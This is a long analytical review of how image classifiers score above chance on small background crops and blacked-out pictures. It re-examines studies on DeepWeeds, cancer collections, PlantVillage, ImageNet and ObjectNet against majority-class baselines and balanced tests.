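DeepWeeds has eight classes for species of weed and a ninth for pictures with none of them. Olsen and colleagues count 9,106 of the 17,509 pictures in the ninth class, or 52.0%. A program that always answered "no weed" would therefore score about 52%, and accuracy on the cropped images averaged 51.7%. The 41-point gain over random guessing disappears when the baseline is majority-class accuracy, which is the right one here.

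Macro recall also shows that the networks were giving one answer nearly every time. Recall is the share of a class's pictures that a classifier gets right, and macro recall is the unweighted average of recall across the classes. A program that labels every picture "no weed" has a recall of 100% on one class and zero on the other eight, so its macro recall is one ninth, or 11.1%. The networks' macro recall on DeepWeeds crops stayed close to 11%. When Dalal and colleagues tested with equal numbers from all nine classes, accuracy also fell to about chance, as it must for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

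"No weed" is also a sensible answer for a corner of a picture that contains no weed. The networks had learned to give this answer for pictures of bare ground and other plants, which is what many of the corners show. The test counts it as an error whenever there is a weed elsewhere in the picture.

Dalal and colleagues don't report the size of the largest class in WeedCrop or OpenSprayer, but one can work it out from another number they give. They had a program guess at random and computed its macro F1, which is the average over classes of

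$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $R$ is the recall for a class and $P$ is the precision, the share of the answers naming that class that are right. With two classes, random guessing finds half of each, so $R=\tfrac12$. Its precision for a class is simply that class's share of the pictures. If the larger class has share $m$, the guesser's macro F1 is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{m}{m+\frac12}+\frac{1-m}{\frac32-m}\right].$$

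For WeedCrop the reported value is 38.7%, which gives an $m$ of about 93%. The networks' scores of 91.1% on crops and 92.2% on whole pictures are therefore no better than always naming the more common class, so it is unclear whether most of the networks had learned to tell the two classes apart, even from whole pictures. The small drop in score from whole pictures to crops is thus very weak evidence about backgrounds.

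After balancing, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 had an accuracy of 50%, a macro precision of 25% and a macro F1 of 33% on WeedCrop crops, exactly the scores a network would get by always giving the same answer. DenseNet121 and VGG16 did better, with a macro precision of about 77%. But the smaller class has only about 40 of the roughly 564 test pictures, so the balanced test had about 80, and the accuracy of random guessing on 80 pictures has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Dalal and colleagues drew only one balanced sample, and they acknowledge that small balanced samples could make the results noisy.

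OpenSprayer is the opposite case. By the same formula, its larger class makes up about 81% of the pictures, so no combination of network and crop position clearly beat majority-class accuracy, and the average of 70.2% is well below it. Yet all four networks stayed above chance after balancing. To see how both can be true, suppose 80 out of 100 pictures show no weed and 20 show one, and a network classifies about 70% of each group correctly. It gets 56 and 14 right, or 70 in all, fewer than the 80 it would get by always answering "no weed". With equal numbers of each, it would still score 70%, while guessing would score 50%.

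When classes are unbalanced, a network can thus score below the majority baseline despite having learned real information from the fragments, or far above chance without having learned any. Testing on balanced classes distinguishes these cases. OpenSprayer's balanced sample was also much larger, at around 760 pictures, which makes it the study's best evidence that a network trained in the ordinary way can classify fragments. It is less certain that the fragments lacked the object, because these are field pictures taken for a spraying machine and a weed can grow in the corner of the frame.

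The competition that released the Cassava pictures labelled 13,158 of the 21,397 (61.5%) as mosaic disease, and every crop result was below that percentage. With balanced classes, ResNet50V2 was clearly above chance on the crops and InceptionV3 marginally above it, while DenseNet121 and VGG16 were around chance or below it. All four were trained on the same pictures, so the results evidently depend on the network as well as the dataset.

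### Thirteen cancer datasets

Class size is a bigger problem in a cancer-image study by the same research group. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) used thirteen well-known collections of skin photographs, breast ultrasound, chest scans and microscope slides. They reduced every collection to two classes, cancer and no cancer, and cut the same five squares of 20 by 20 pixels. They trained the networks on these crops, generally starting from ImageNet pretraining. They report accuracies of up to 93% on crops without medical content and compare these with a chance level of 50%.

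The 93% comes from DermaMNIST, a collection of skin photographs. All four networks scored 93.42% on all four corners, so sixteen experiments gave the same result. Networks of different designs that learned something from different corners would make different mistakes. Their scores would match exactly if every network put every picture in the same class and 93.42% of the test pictures belonged to that class. VGG16 also scored the same on every corner of the breast ultrasound pictures (73.08%) and on every crop of the skin collection ISIC-2016 (80.21%).

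Okonoda and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated several experiments with classes of equal size, but their tables suggest that at least some of the test sets were still unequal. On ISIC-2018, another set of skin images, the networks scored about 63% on crops while finding between 1.6% and 8.2% of the cancers. When two classes are the same size, accuracy is the average of their recalls, so a recall of 8.2% on one class caps accuracy at 54.1%. The networks could have reached 63% only if the other class was larger. The table for the balanced ultrasound pictures has the same figures as the one for ISIC-2018, in a slightly different order, so the figures can't be right for both datasets.

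PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of bowel tissue, has the same problem. In the supposedly balanced experiment, Inception V3 scored 81.36% on three of the four corners, with 100% recall and 81.36% precision. (The table prints these values under the wrong headings, but only this assignment fits the F1 formula.) The network gave every picture the same answer, and 81.36% of the pictures belonged to that class. The other networks scored at most 1.6 points higher.

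Some of the results on microscope slides probably reflect information in the crops. In the original PathMNIST experiment, without balancing, Inception V3 reached 90.07% on centre crops, well above 81.36% if the test pictures were the same. A microscope slide is tissue nearly from edge to edge, so a small crop shows the colour of the stain and the texture of the cells rather than a blank background, though this is too little for a pathologist to make a diagnosis.

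The colour could also identify the patient. BreakHis, a collection of breast tissue images, has 7,909 pictures from only 82 people. Okonoda and colleagues don't mention keeping each person's pictures together when splitting the data. Without that precaution, a network can match a test crop to training crops from the same patient. At the lowest magnification, about 68% of the BreakHis pictures show cancer, so always answering "cancer" would score about 68% on a test set with the same mix. Two of the networks scored between 55% and 58% on crops, a third network about 68%, and VGG16 about 72%. With 405 pictures per class, most networks reportedly reached 70% to 80%, which would be a substantial effect if the test set really was balanced.

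Okonoda and colleagues also checked the effect of pretraining directly by training the networks on ISIC-2016 with and without ImageNet weights, for the same number of passes through the data. Pretraining improved scores on whole pictures but, except with VGG16, did not raise scores on crops by much. They conclude that the bias comes from the dataset, not from ImageNet. Their reasoning is sound, but ISIC-2016 is a poor test case because its crop scores may mostly reflect the size of the larger class.

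### Eight pixels of PlantVillage

PlantVillage shows the difference between crop-trained and crop-tested results most clearly, because researchers have used it for both. Each picture shows a single leaf, healthy or diseased, which the dataset's makers picked, laid on a grey or black background and photographed outdoors with one camera. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) kept only eight pixels of each picture, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on them. The forest classified 49.0% of the test pictures correctly into 38 classes, against 2.6% by chance.

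The classes are unequal, but the largest holds only about a tenth of the pictures, so always guessing that class can't explain this result, as it could for DeepWeeds. Noyan also ran a control on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits centred on a uniform background. Using eight pixels from the edges gave 11.7% accuracy, against 10% by chance. About 11% of MNIST's digits are ones, the most common digit, which accounts for nearly all of the excess.

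Since the backgrounds are plain sheets with no natural connection to any disease, Noyan attributes the 49% to capture bias, such as differences in light between photographic sessions. An earlier study by Mohanty and colleagues cut the leaves out of their backgrounds and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Noyan argues, much as Shamir did about faces, that removing the background does not remove this bias, because conditions such as light and focus affect the leaf too. To show this, he measured the blur of each picture and trained a random forest on that one number. It scored 11.7% with whole pictures and 10.0% with the leaves alone. These scores are hard to interpret without a balanced test, because always naming the largest class would do about as well, so the eight-pixel result is much stronger evidence.

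The crop-tested networks of Dalal and colleagues averaged only 12.9% on PlantVillage, against 6.7% by chance, even though they had 400 pixels instead of eight. Crop-training measures how much information about the class a given type of classifier can find in the fragment, whereas crop-testing measures only how much of that information a network learned from whole pictures and can still use when the rest of the picture is missing.

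A network can fail on crops for reasons unrelated to the crops' content. It may have learned to recognise the leaf and had little need for the background. Or it may rely on the background in whole pictures but fail on the crop because a square 20 pixels wide, enlarged to 224, is a blur unlike anything in its training. Low accuracy on crops therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the background when it classifies whole pictures.

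The difference in design is probably not the only reason for the gap between 49.0% and 12.9%. The versions of PlantVillage had different numbers of classes, 38 and 15. Noyan's eight pixels also came from all around the frame, so they could capture uneven lighting across the sheet, which a single square cannot. A cleaner comparison would train one network on crops and another on whole pictures from the same version, then test both on the same crops.

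Molhi (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, trained a network on whole pictures and tested it on the entire background instead of a small square. On the 15-class version, it scored 98.97% on the originals, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. The background score is well above the 6.7% expected from guessing and nearly twice the average for small crops, although the two networks aren't strictly comparable because Molhi's training included a stage that manipulated the backgrounds. The network scored far higher on leaves alone than on backgrounds alone, so it was mostly using the leaf pixels. By Noyan's argument, those pixels can carry traces of the session too.

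### Evidence from other research groups

Shamir is an author of nearly every study that uses the 20-pixel square: the 2015 comparison, the 2021 and 2024 papers on networks, and the 2026 studies of objects, cancer and agriculture. The later studies made few changes to the method and continued to compare scores with uniform guessing. Noyan and Molhi, who work independently of Shamir, confirm that PlantVillage backgrounds carry information about the class. No similarly independent study has replicated the Imagenette figure.

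There is more independent work on chest X-rays, though it uses other methods. Earlier research, described in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), found that networks can identify almost perfectly which hospital produced an X-ray. Pneumonia was more common at some of those hospitals than at others, so knowing the hospital helped to predict the disease.

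Majeed and colleagues (2020) tested twelve established network designs and one of their own for detecting COVID-19 in three public collections of chest X-rays, and drew heat maps of the regions that most influenced each answer. According to Erukude and colleagues, only a few of the maps centred on the lungs. Many highlighted areas outside the chest, and some of these areas overlapped with text printed on the X-ray. A heat map is weaker evidence than a fragment test because it indicates which regions influenced a network's answer but does not measure how accurate the network would be with those regions alone.

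Maguolo and Nanni made that measurement in *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images* (2021). They blacked out the middle of every X-ray, which removes most of the lungs, and trained networks on the outer part. The results were very similar to those with complete X-rays. The outer part shows far more than a blank corner would, since it can include the shoulders, the edge of the ribcage and any printed marks. But the COVID-19 X-rays and the others came from different collections, so a network could separate the two classes by recognising the collection, much as in Torralba and Efros's game of naming the dataset.

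## What in a blank-looking fragment gives the class away?

A classifier that names the object from a crop of 20 by 20 pixels could be using traces of how the picture was taken and processed, the colour and texture of the surroundings, or the texture of the object itself, if the crop includes some of it. Camera and processing traces that reveal the class are a flaw in the dataset. The surroundings may be useful outside the dataset too, and the classifier ought to use the object's texture. Accuracy on crops alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have tried several experiments that might.

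### What 400 pixels can hold

Suppose the light dims slightly after one class is photographed and before the next, making every pixel one level darker on a scale of 0 to 255. If the random noise in each pixel has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4 levels, no single pixel reveals the change. But the average of $n$ pixels with independent noise has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For 400 pixels that is 0.2 levels, a fifth of the one-level change. A program that computes averages can therefore tell the two classes apart almost every time, even though a person sees identical grey squares.

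Model and Shamir also suspect that the temperature of the camera's sensor plays a part. A warm sensor produces more noise, so pictures taken late in a long session can be slightly grainier. A program can estimate the noise level from 400 pixels to within about 3.5%, which is enough to detect an increase of about 10%. Photographers also differ in how they focus. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike, but only if there is detail to blur. A bare wall looks much the same in and out of focus, and focus doesn't affect sensor noise, which arises behind the lens. Focus is therefore a better explanation for crops of leaves or cloth than for blank ones.

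Processing leaves traces too. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the finer variations in each. A 20-pixel square always contains at least one complete block, so it can show how heavily the file was compressed. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels in a pattern that depends on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou used traces of this kind to explain their results on meaningless textures.

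These properties give the class away only if they vary with it, which happens easily when somebody photographs all of one object and then all of the next. Model and Shamir name three such arrangements: one session per class, one photographer per class, and one video per class, with the frames saved as separate pictures. Each ties light, temperature and focus to the class together, so even a very high score on blank crops, such as those from NEC Animals, doesn't show which of these properties the classifier used.

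The same thing happens outside object recognition. As Model and Shamir recount, Shamir found in 2011 that removing the cells from microscope pictures barely changed how well a program classified the pictures. Bock and Shamir kept only one second of silence from the start of each speech recording, which contains noise from the room and the microphone but no speech, and a program still identified the speaker's accent with very high accuracy.

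The microscopy result is a little less clear-cut, because cutting out a cell can leave a cell-shaped hole, and Model and Shamir don't say how Shamir filled the gaps. If the outlines survived, the images still showed the number and shape of the cells. Still, if a program does about as well without the cells as with them, its score on the complete pictures is poor evidence that it has measured anything biological.

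### Training on one collection and testing on another

Model and Shamir trained the classifier on crops from one collection and tested it on crops from another to find out whether the crops contained information about the object. Fur and car paint should look roughly alike in any collection, but lighting should differ between photo sessions. They used cars and animals, two classes that four of their benchmarks share, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each row of the table is a test collection and each column is a training collection.

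| Tested on | Trained on PASCAL | Trained on SUN2012 | Trained on MSRCORID | Trained on Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 62.7% | 49.2% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| SUN2012 | 50.5% | 68.5% | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| MSRCORID | 49.2% | 50.8% | 70.2% | 51.5% |
| Caltech 101 | 48.9% | 50.2% | 51.4% | 72.6% |

Accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 72.6% within a collection and from 48.4% to 52.1% between collections, where it averaged 50.4%. A smaller experiment with cars and people had similar results. Accuracy was about 71% within Caltech 101 and 64% within PASCAL, but 52.0% and 49.3% between them.

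Nearly everything the classifier had learned was therefore specific to one collection. It could have been using traces of cameras and processing, the habits of whoever chose the pictures, or both. It probably wasn't relying on simple context rules, such as "green means animal, grey means car", because those should have worked to some extent in all four collections.

Model and Shamir go further and conclude that the crops contain no information the classifier could use to identify the object, which doesn't follow. Suppose the crops of cars in one collection have an average brightness of 120 and those of animals 110, while in a second collection the averages are 140 and 130. Cars are brighter in both, so brightness carries information about the class. But a classifier trained on the first collection will put the boundary near 115, label practically every crop in the second collection a car,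 and score 50%. Any general difference between two collections in brightness, sharpness or scale can hide a shared cue like this. Wndchrm is vulnerable because it compares a test crop's descriptors directly with those of the training crops.

Classifiers that see whole pictures also do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. The car classifiers of Torralba and Efros lost about half their average precision, even though the pictures showed cars. The crop classifiers lost almost all of their advantage over guessing, which suggests that they had learned little, if any, information about the objects.

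The samples were too small to measure how slight the effect was. In each run, Caltech 101 and SUN2012 supplied four test crops per class, MSRCORID eight and PASCAL twelve, so a test on Caltech 101 used only eight crops. Even with 20 runs and all twelve pairings combined, the average accuracy between collections has a standard error of at least about one percentage point, so a real effect of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment also did not include ImageNet, so it gives no direct evidence about ImageNet crops.

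Training on three collections together and testing on the fourth would be more informative, because training would favour cues that the collections share. Giving all four the same average brightness and sharpness beforehand would remove some of the differences that can hide these cues.

### Altering the whole picture

A fragment test needs a part of the picture that should be uninformative, and a microscope slide or a close-up may have none. For such cases, Erukude and colleagues proposed altering every whole picture in a dataset, training and testing a new network on the altered pictures, and comparing its accuracy with that of a network trained and tested on the originals. They reason that an alteration damages visible content, including context, but may preserve hidden traces of how the pictures were acquired, or even make them clearer. If accuracy holds steady or rises, that would then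 be a warning sign of dataset bias.

They tested the idea on the same six datasets as in their corner-crop experiments, again with VGG16. Imagenette and Natural Images contain photographs from many sources. They count the CT scans, COIL-20 and Yale Faces as controlled collections that earlier work had shown to be biased, and Caltech 20 as a mixture.

One of the alterations is the Fourier transform, the map of waves that Wndchrm also uses. Another, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of the 5 by 5 square around it, which removes specks of noise but keeps most edges. The wavelet transform separates coarse content from fine detail while keeping track of where each detail is. In its simplest form, the Haar wavelet, it takes each block of four pixels, with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, and computes

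$$A=\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad H=\frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad V=\frac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad D=\frac{a-b-c+d}{2}.$$

The values of $A$ form a smaller copy of the picture, while $H$, $V$ and $D$ record differences between neighbouring pixels. In a blank corner with a brightness of 100 and noise of about one level, $A$ is close to 200, and $H$, $V$ and $D$ contain only noise. The transform therefore separates the noise from the much larger brightness values, which could plausibly make an artefact easier for a network to learn.

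The table combines the paper's results with the corner-crop results from *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, the thesis on which the paper is based. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy for whole pictures, then for 20 by 20 pixel crops.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Fourier | Haar wavelet | Median filter | Median, then Haar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
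| Imagenette | 59 / 17 | 38 / 10 | 50 / 13 | 55 / 13.9 | 49.5 / 14 |
| Natural Images | 85 / 27.6 | 76.8 / 22 | 72.8 / 24.5 | 81.7 / 23.5 | 70.2 / 22.5 |
| Lung CT scans | 70 / 44 | 54 / 40 | 69 / 56 | 69 / 42 | 70.5 / 33.4 |
| COIL-20 | 100 / 27.8 | 80 / 26 | 100 / 31.4 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 30 |
| Yale Faces | 70 / 17.7 | 60 / 13 | 80 / 16 | 70 / 17 | 80 / 11 |
| Caltech 20 | 36.6 / 12.7 | 30 / 12 | 35 / 12.5 | 39 / 12.2 | 36 / 13 |

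The Fourier transform lowered accuracy everywhere. Erukude and colleagues think this is because VGG16 detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring points on a Fourier map don't correspond to neighbouring places in the scene. They consider the wavelet transform and the median filter more useful. On whole pictures, both lowered accuracy for the two collections from many sources, while accuracy for the controlled collections held steady or improved. They conclude that these alterations can distinguish context from artefacts.

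The falls in accuracy are well supported. On Imagenette, the Haar wavelet lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, or about 170 of the 1,904 test pictures. The evidence from the controlled collections is much weaker. Accuracy on COIL-20 was already 100%, so it couldn't rise, and on the CT scans it changed by a point or less except under the Fourier transform. That leaves Yale Faces, where accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the wavelet. The paper describes this set as 165 photographs, with 15% for testing, which makes about 25 test pictures, so the rise amounts to two or three faces.

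According to the thesis, the set also included flipped copies, bringing it to 495 pictures, 90 of them in the test set. A ten-point difference between two scores would then be nine pictures, or about one and a half standard errors of the difference. Even this overstates the evidence, because up to three pictures can be versions of the same photograph, so they are not independent tests.

If the reasoning is right, the corner crops should show the pattern most clearly, since a blank corner of a controlled picture should contain little except artefacts. The best support comes from the CT scans, where the wavelet raised accuracy from 44% to 56%, or 27 more correct answers out of 224. But applying the median filter first, a combination Erukude and colleagues also recommend, lowered accuracy to 33.4%. On COIL-20, the wavelet added five correct answers out of 140. On Yale Faces, the wavelet lowered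 accuracy on the crops and the combination lowered it further, the opposite of the predicted effect.

Accuracy on whole pictures from the controlled collections may also have held steady simply because some of those collections are easy. Most COIL-20 test views have a near-identical neighbour in the training set, so a network can still match them after they lose a lot of detail. Imagenette's pictures vary far more, and any loss of detail lowers accuracy. A network that recognised clean, well-separated shapes perfectly would also stay accurate after the wavelet transform, and the proposed rule would wrongly flag it as biased.

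The Haar transform is also reversible, since $A$, $H$, $V$ and $D$ determine the four pixels exactly. If the network receives all four values, the transform neither adds nor removes information, and a change in accuracy reflects how easily VGG16 learns from the new format. To check the method, one could take a single collection, make a copy with a faint brightness shift for each class, and see whether the alterations distinguish the two versions. Erukude and colleagues report no such control. They warn that their method can miss biases, but it can also flag biases that aren't there.

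### Shuffling the pieces

The thesis also trains and tests VGG16 on scrambled pictures, made by cutting each picture into square tiles and shuffling them. Tiles one pixel wide preserve only the pixel values, while tiles 16 or 32 pixels wide also preserve small patches of texture.

| Dataset | Chance | 1-pixel tiles | 16-pixel tiles | 32-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10% | 10% | 28.4% | 30.3% |
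| Natural Images | 14.3% | 40.5% | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| Lung CT scans | 25% | 38% | 44% | 42% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| Yale Faces | 6.7% | 18.8% | 9% | 13.3% |
| Caltech 20 | 5% | 11.6% | 14.1% | 8.1% |

These pictures still contain the whole object, in pieces, so scores above chance aren't necessarily signs of bias. The thesis treats them as such because people can't recognise most of the pictures. But a 16-pixel tile can show fur or brickwork, which could explain the 28.4% on Imagenette without any artefact. Even single pixels can hold information about the object. COIL-20 shows objects against black, so the number of black pixels roughly indicates an object's size wherever the pixels end up.

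The COIL-20 scores also fall as the tiles get larger, from 20% to 13% to 10%. Larger tiles preserve all the information in single pixels, plus some of their arrangement, so the decline must come either from luck, with only 140 test pictures, or from VGG16's difficulty in learning from these images. Similarly, Imagenette's 10% with single pixels may mean that the overall mix of colours doesn't help identify the class, or that VGG16 learns badly from images that look like television static. A simple classifier given only a count of each colour would better test whether the colours alone help.

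### What the networks respond to

A more direct approach is to look inside a network while it processes a fragment. In a follow-up to the agricultural crop study, Dalal and colleagues examined the same four kinds of network on five of that study's plant datasets, using fragments from the centre and each corner of the images. They selected 50 neurons from each of three layers per network, treating each filter as a neuron and averaging its response over the fragment. They then looked for visual properties that made each neuron respond.

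For each neuron, a program searched for a rule that separated the crops that produced strong responses from those that produced weak ones. The rules used measurements much like Wndchrm's. One rule might be that the strength of a certain texture lies between two values. Dalal and colleagues tested each rule on crops they had held back. A rule passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to crops that fitted it, and if a fitting crop produced a stronger response than a non-fitting one in roughly two out of three comparisons.

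Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a family of measurements, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. By chance alone, at most about 5% would pass. Rules about edges passed most often (64.5%), followed by two kinds of texture measurement (60.9% and 48.5%). Rules about the distribution of brightness at several scales passed only 4.5% of the time. The average pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest.

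The study can't show that texture gives the class away and lighting doesn't. Dalal and colleagues asked a language model which measurements to test in which layers, and it recommended basic brightness statistics and colour only for early layers, which the study did not examine, so two of the main candidate cues were never tested. Edges and one of the texture families were tested only in the middle layers, where pass rates were generally highest. A neuron may also respond to edges that don't help predict the class, and Dalal and colleagues say that their associations don't establish what causes a network's answers.

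They also compared the pass rates with the gain over uniform guessing that each dataset had shown in the crop study.

| Dataset | Crop accuracy above uniform chance (percentage points) | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford 102 Flower | 0.7 | 28.0% |

There is no visible relationship across the five datasets (the rank correlation is about −0.1), but with so few datasets even a fairly strong relationship could fail to appear. The measure of bias is also unreliable, because WeedCrop's gain comes almost entirely from its unequal class sizes. So the result leaves open whether neurons in more biased networks respond to different properties.

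### The unexplained signal in ImageNet

ImageNet contains at least one documented artefact of this kind, a watermark associated with the class "carton", which Li and colleagues identified in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Outside ImageNet, Dalal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in which a model recognised horses by a watermark from the pictures' source and aeroplanes by artificial padding. Padding lies at the edge of a picture, so a corner crop would include it.

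However, the carton watermark can't explain much of the ImageNet crop result. In the 2015 experiment, the classifier got about 45 more crops right per run than it would have by guessing. Each class had 12 test crops, so even if "carton" was among the 689 classes and all its crops contained the watermark, the watermark would account for at most 12 of the 45. The rest would have to come from similar artefacts in other classes or from a weaker cue that many classes share.

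When the researchers applied a median filter to the Imagenette corners, accuracy fell from 17% to 13.9%, so a little over half of the gain over chance survived a treatment that removes most pixel-level noise. The cue that survived may be colour or brightness. The cue that was lost may be camera noise, but it could just as well be the fine texture of grass or gravel, which the filter also removes. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers converted the pictures to grey and then applied a Fourier transform. This could be because colour carried most of the signal, or because VGG16 generally has difficulty with Fourier maps.

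The crop studies of ImageNet and Imagenette leave several explanations untested, although each would be fairly easy to check.

| Possible source of the signal | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| Texture of the object | Take crops only from outside the boxes that ImageNet's organisers drew around objects |
| Colour of the surroundings | Classify crops by average colour alone, then again after giving all crops the same average colour |
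| Plain backgrounds, as in catalogue photographs | Leave out crops that are entirely white or black |
| Compression and original size | Shrink and recompress all pictures in the same way before cropping |
| Several pictures from one photographer or series | Keep each photographer's pictures on one side of the split between training and test |

Catalogue photographs provide a cue distinct from both context and camera noise. If an image search returns many shop pictures for "teapot" and few for "hippopotamus", a pure white corner makes "teapot" the more likely class. This cue comes from where people publish pictures of teapots, and it is missing when a teapot is photographed in a kitchen.

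### Collecting pictures without these cues

Most of the controlled collections' problems come from photographing one class at a time, and Model and Shamir recommend taking the pictures in random order. If a photographer takes one picture of each object in turn, a change in the light or a warming sensor affects all classes alike. The change still adds noise to the dataset but no longer predicts the label. Random order takes more work, because someone has to reposition an object for every picture. It is quicker to film each toy continuously on a turntable, as was done for NEC Animals.

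The same principle applies to people and equipment. Model and Shamir advise using one photographer or assigning pictures to photographers at random, and leaving the camera and tripod untouched until the work is finished. For collections from the web, they recommend many collectors, with no one responsible for a particular class. Otherwise one person's taste in pictures can become a cue for the class that person collected.

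They also suggest taking the training and test pictures in separate sessions. A network may still learn that the boats were slightly darker on Monday, but that rule won't help if Tuesday's light is different, so the test score will better reflect how well the network recognises boats. This doesn't work if the cause recurs. If the photographer works through the classes in the same order on both days, the sensor may warm up in the same way each time and leave the same trace on the same classes. Separate sessions therefore work best when the classes are also photographed in random order.

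Model and Shamir propose running the fragment test on a new benchmark before its release. The cancer and plant studies suggest that the makers should publish the crop accuracy for several positions, the majority-class accuracy, the number of test pictures, and a result with classes of equal size alongside the benchmark. A high score on crops that exclude the object and its usual surroundings would show that the collection needs repair. A low score would be less conclusive, because another classifier might use a cue that the first one did not.

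A more ambitious remedy is to design the test set so that common shortcuts stop working. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) did this with 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 classes. Paid workers took the pictures in their own homes. Their instructions specified the object and a randomly chosen background, rotation and camera viewpoint, so a chair might lie on its back on a bed. ImageNet also contains 113 of the classes, so researchers could test existing networks without retraining them.

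Barbu and colleagues report that those ImageNet-trained networks performed 40–45% worse on ObjectNet. The networks came out between 2012 and 2018, so the gap may be different for current models. ObjectNet is easier in one respect, since its objects are mostly centred and unobstructed.

The fall doesn't measure reliance on backgrounds alone, because turning a chair upside down or photographing it from above changes how the chair itself looks. A network that ignored the background completely could still do worse. The fall doesn't isolate the effect of camera traces either, although the traces linked to ImageNet's classes are unlikely to reappear with the same labels in an independently collected test set.

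ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid using the pictures to adjust a model in any way. Every picture has a one-pixel red border, which users must remove just before testing. The border should help to identify any pictures that later turn up in training data.

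## How much of ImageNet can be classified with the object removed?

A crop of 20 by 20 pixels leaves out almost all of a photograph. A larger test removes the object and keeps the rest of the picture, using ImageNet's bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators drew around the labelled objects. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, were among the first to train deep networks on such backgrounds.

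All 50,000 validation pictures have at least one bounding box, as do 544,539 of the 1.28 million training pictures. Zhu and colleagues made backgrounds by blacking out every box. They dropped training pictures that lost more than half their area, which left 289,031, but tested on all 50,000 validation pictures, including some that were almost entirely black. To make foregrounds, they cropped each picture to the smallest rectangle containing all its boxes and blacked out anything between the boxes. They trained separate copies of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, on whole pictures, foregrounds and backgrounds. They trained a fourth copy, the hybrid, on the foregrounds and the whole pictures that had no boxes.

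| Trained on | Tested on whole pictures | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 58.2% | 50.7% | 3.8% |
| Objects | 33.4% | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Backgrounds | 4.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Hybrid | 52.9% | 61.3% | 3.5% |

The background network's top-1 accuracy was 14.4%, against 0.1% for guessing, and its top-5 accuracy was 29.6%, against 0.5%. Some of this accuracy probably comes from objects left in the images because annotators did not always box every example.

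The object network did slightly better than the whole-picture network, with less than half as many training pictures. Cropping enlarges the object and makes clear which of several objects the label refers to, so this result doesn't mean that backgrounds are harmful.

The whole-picture network scored 3.8% on backgrounds, but this may understate how much it uses them, because the black rectangles were unfamiliar, as crops were to the plant networks. The background network's score fell from 14.4% on backgrounds to 4.3% on whole pictures, although every background pixel was still there. Either the objects disrupted its answers, or it had been relying partly on the black rectangles.

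Zhu and colleagues also looked for the image patches that most strongly activated filters in each network. Individual filters in the object network responded to dog faces or shopfronts. One filter in the background network responded to outdoor scenes found around jetties, viaducts and space shuttles, so at least some of what this network learned was recognisable context.

### People and AlexNet

Few people can remember all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Zhu and colleagues merged them into 127 broader ones and tested volunteers who knew the list. The volunteers spent about two minutes on each of 256 pictures.

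| Pictures | AlexNet, top-1 | People, top-1 | AlexNet, top-5 | People, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 75.3% | 81.3% | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| Backgrounds | 41.7% | 18.4% | 73.8% | 39.8% |

With only 256 pictures, the standard error of the volunteers' 18.4% is about 2.4 percentage points, so luck can't explain the difference on backgrounds. But the comparison favours AlexNet, which had trained on 289,031 blacked-out pictures, while the volunteers were used to seeing objects. The merged classes also differ in size. ImageNet has 116 classes of dog, so if they became a single class, always answering "dog" would score nearly 12%. AlexNet could learn such frequencies and benefit from them on the full validation set. The volunteers saw about two pictures from each of the 127 classes, so knowing which classes were common would probably have helped them less.

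### Combining objects and backgrounds

A background can predict the label and still add little once the object is visible. Zhu and colleagues tested this by combining networks through a weighted sum of their outputs. When they used the annotators' boxes to separate object from background, adding the background network raised the object network's top-1 accuracy from 60.8% to 61.8% and the hybrid network's from 61.3% to 62.5%.

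They also tested the networks without the annotators' boxes. A program proposed 100 rectangles per picture that might contain an object, and they averaged the networks' outputs over all 100. Adding the background network raised the hybrid's accuracy from 45.6% to 48.1%. The ordinary whole-picture network did better, scoring 58.2% alone and 60.4% when combined with the hybrid.

Combining networks usually improves accuracy even if they have learned the same things, because some of their mistakes cancel out. Zhu and colleagues partly tested for this by averaging the whole-picture network over 100 crops, which left its accuracy practically unchanged at 58.1%. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, still think that the method with 100 proposals benefits heavily from averaging. Their objection doesn't apply to the results with annotators' boxes, but those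 results also lack a control for adding a second network, such as combining two object networks with different random starting weights.

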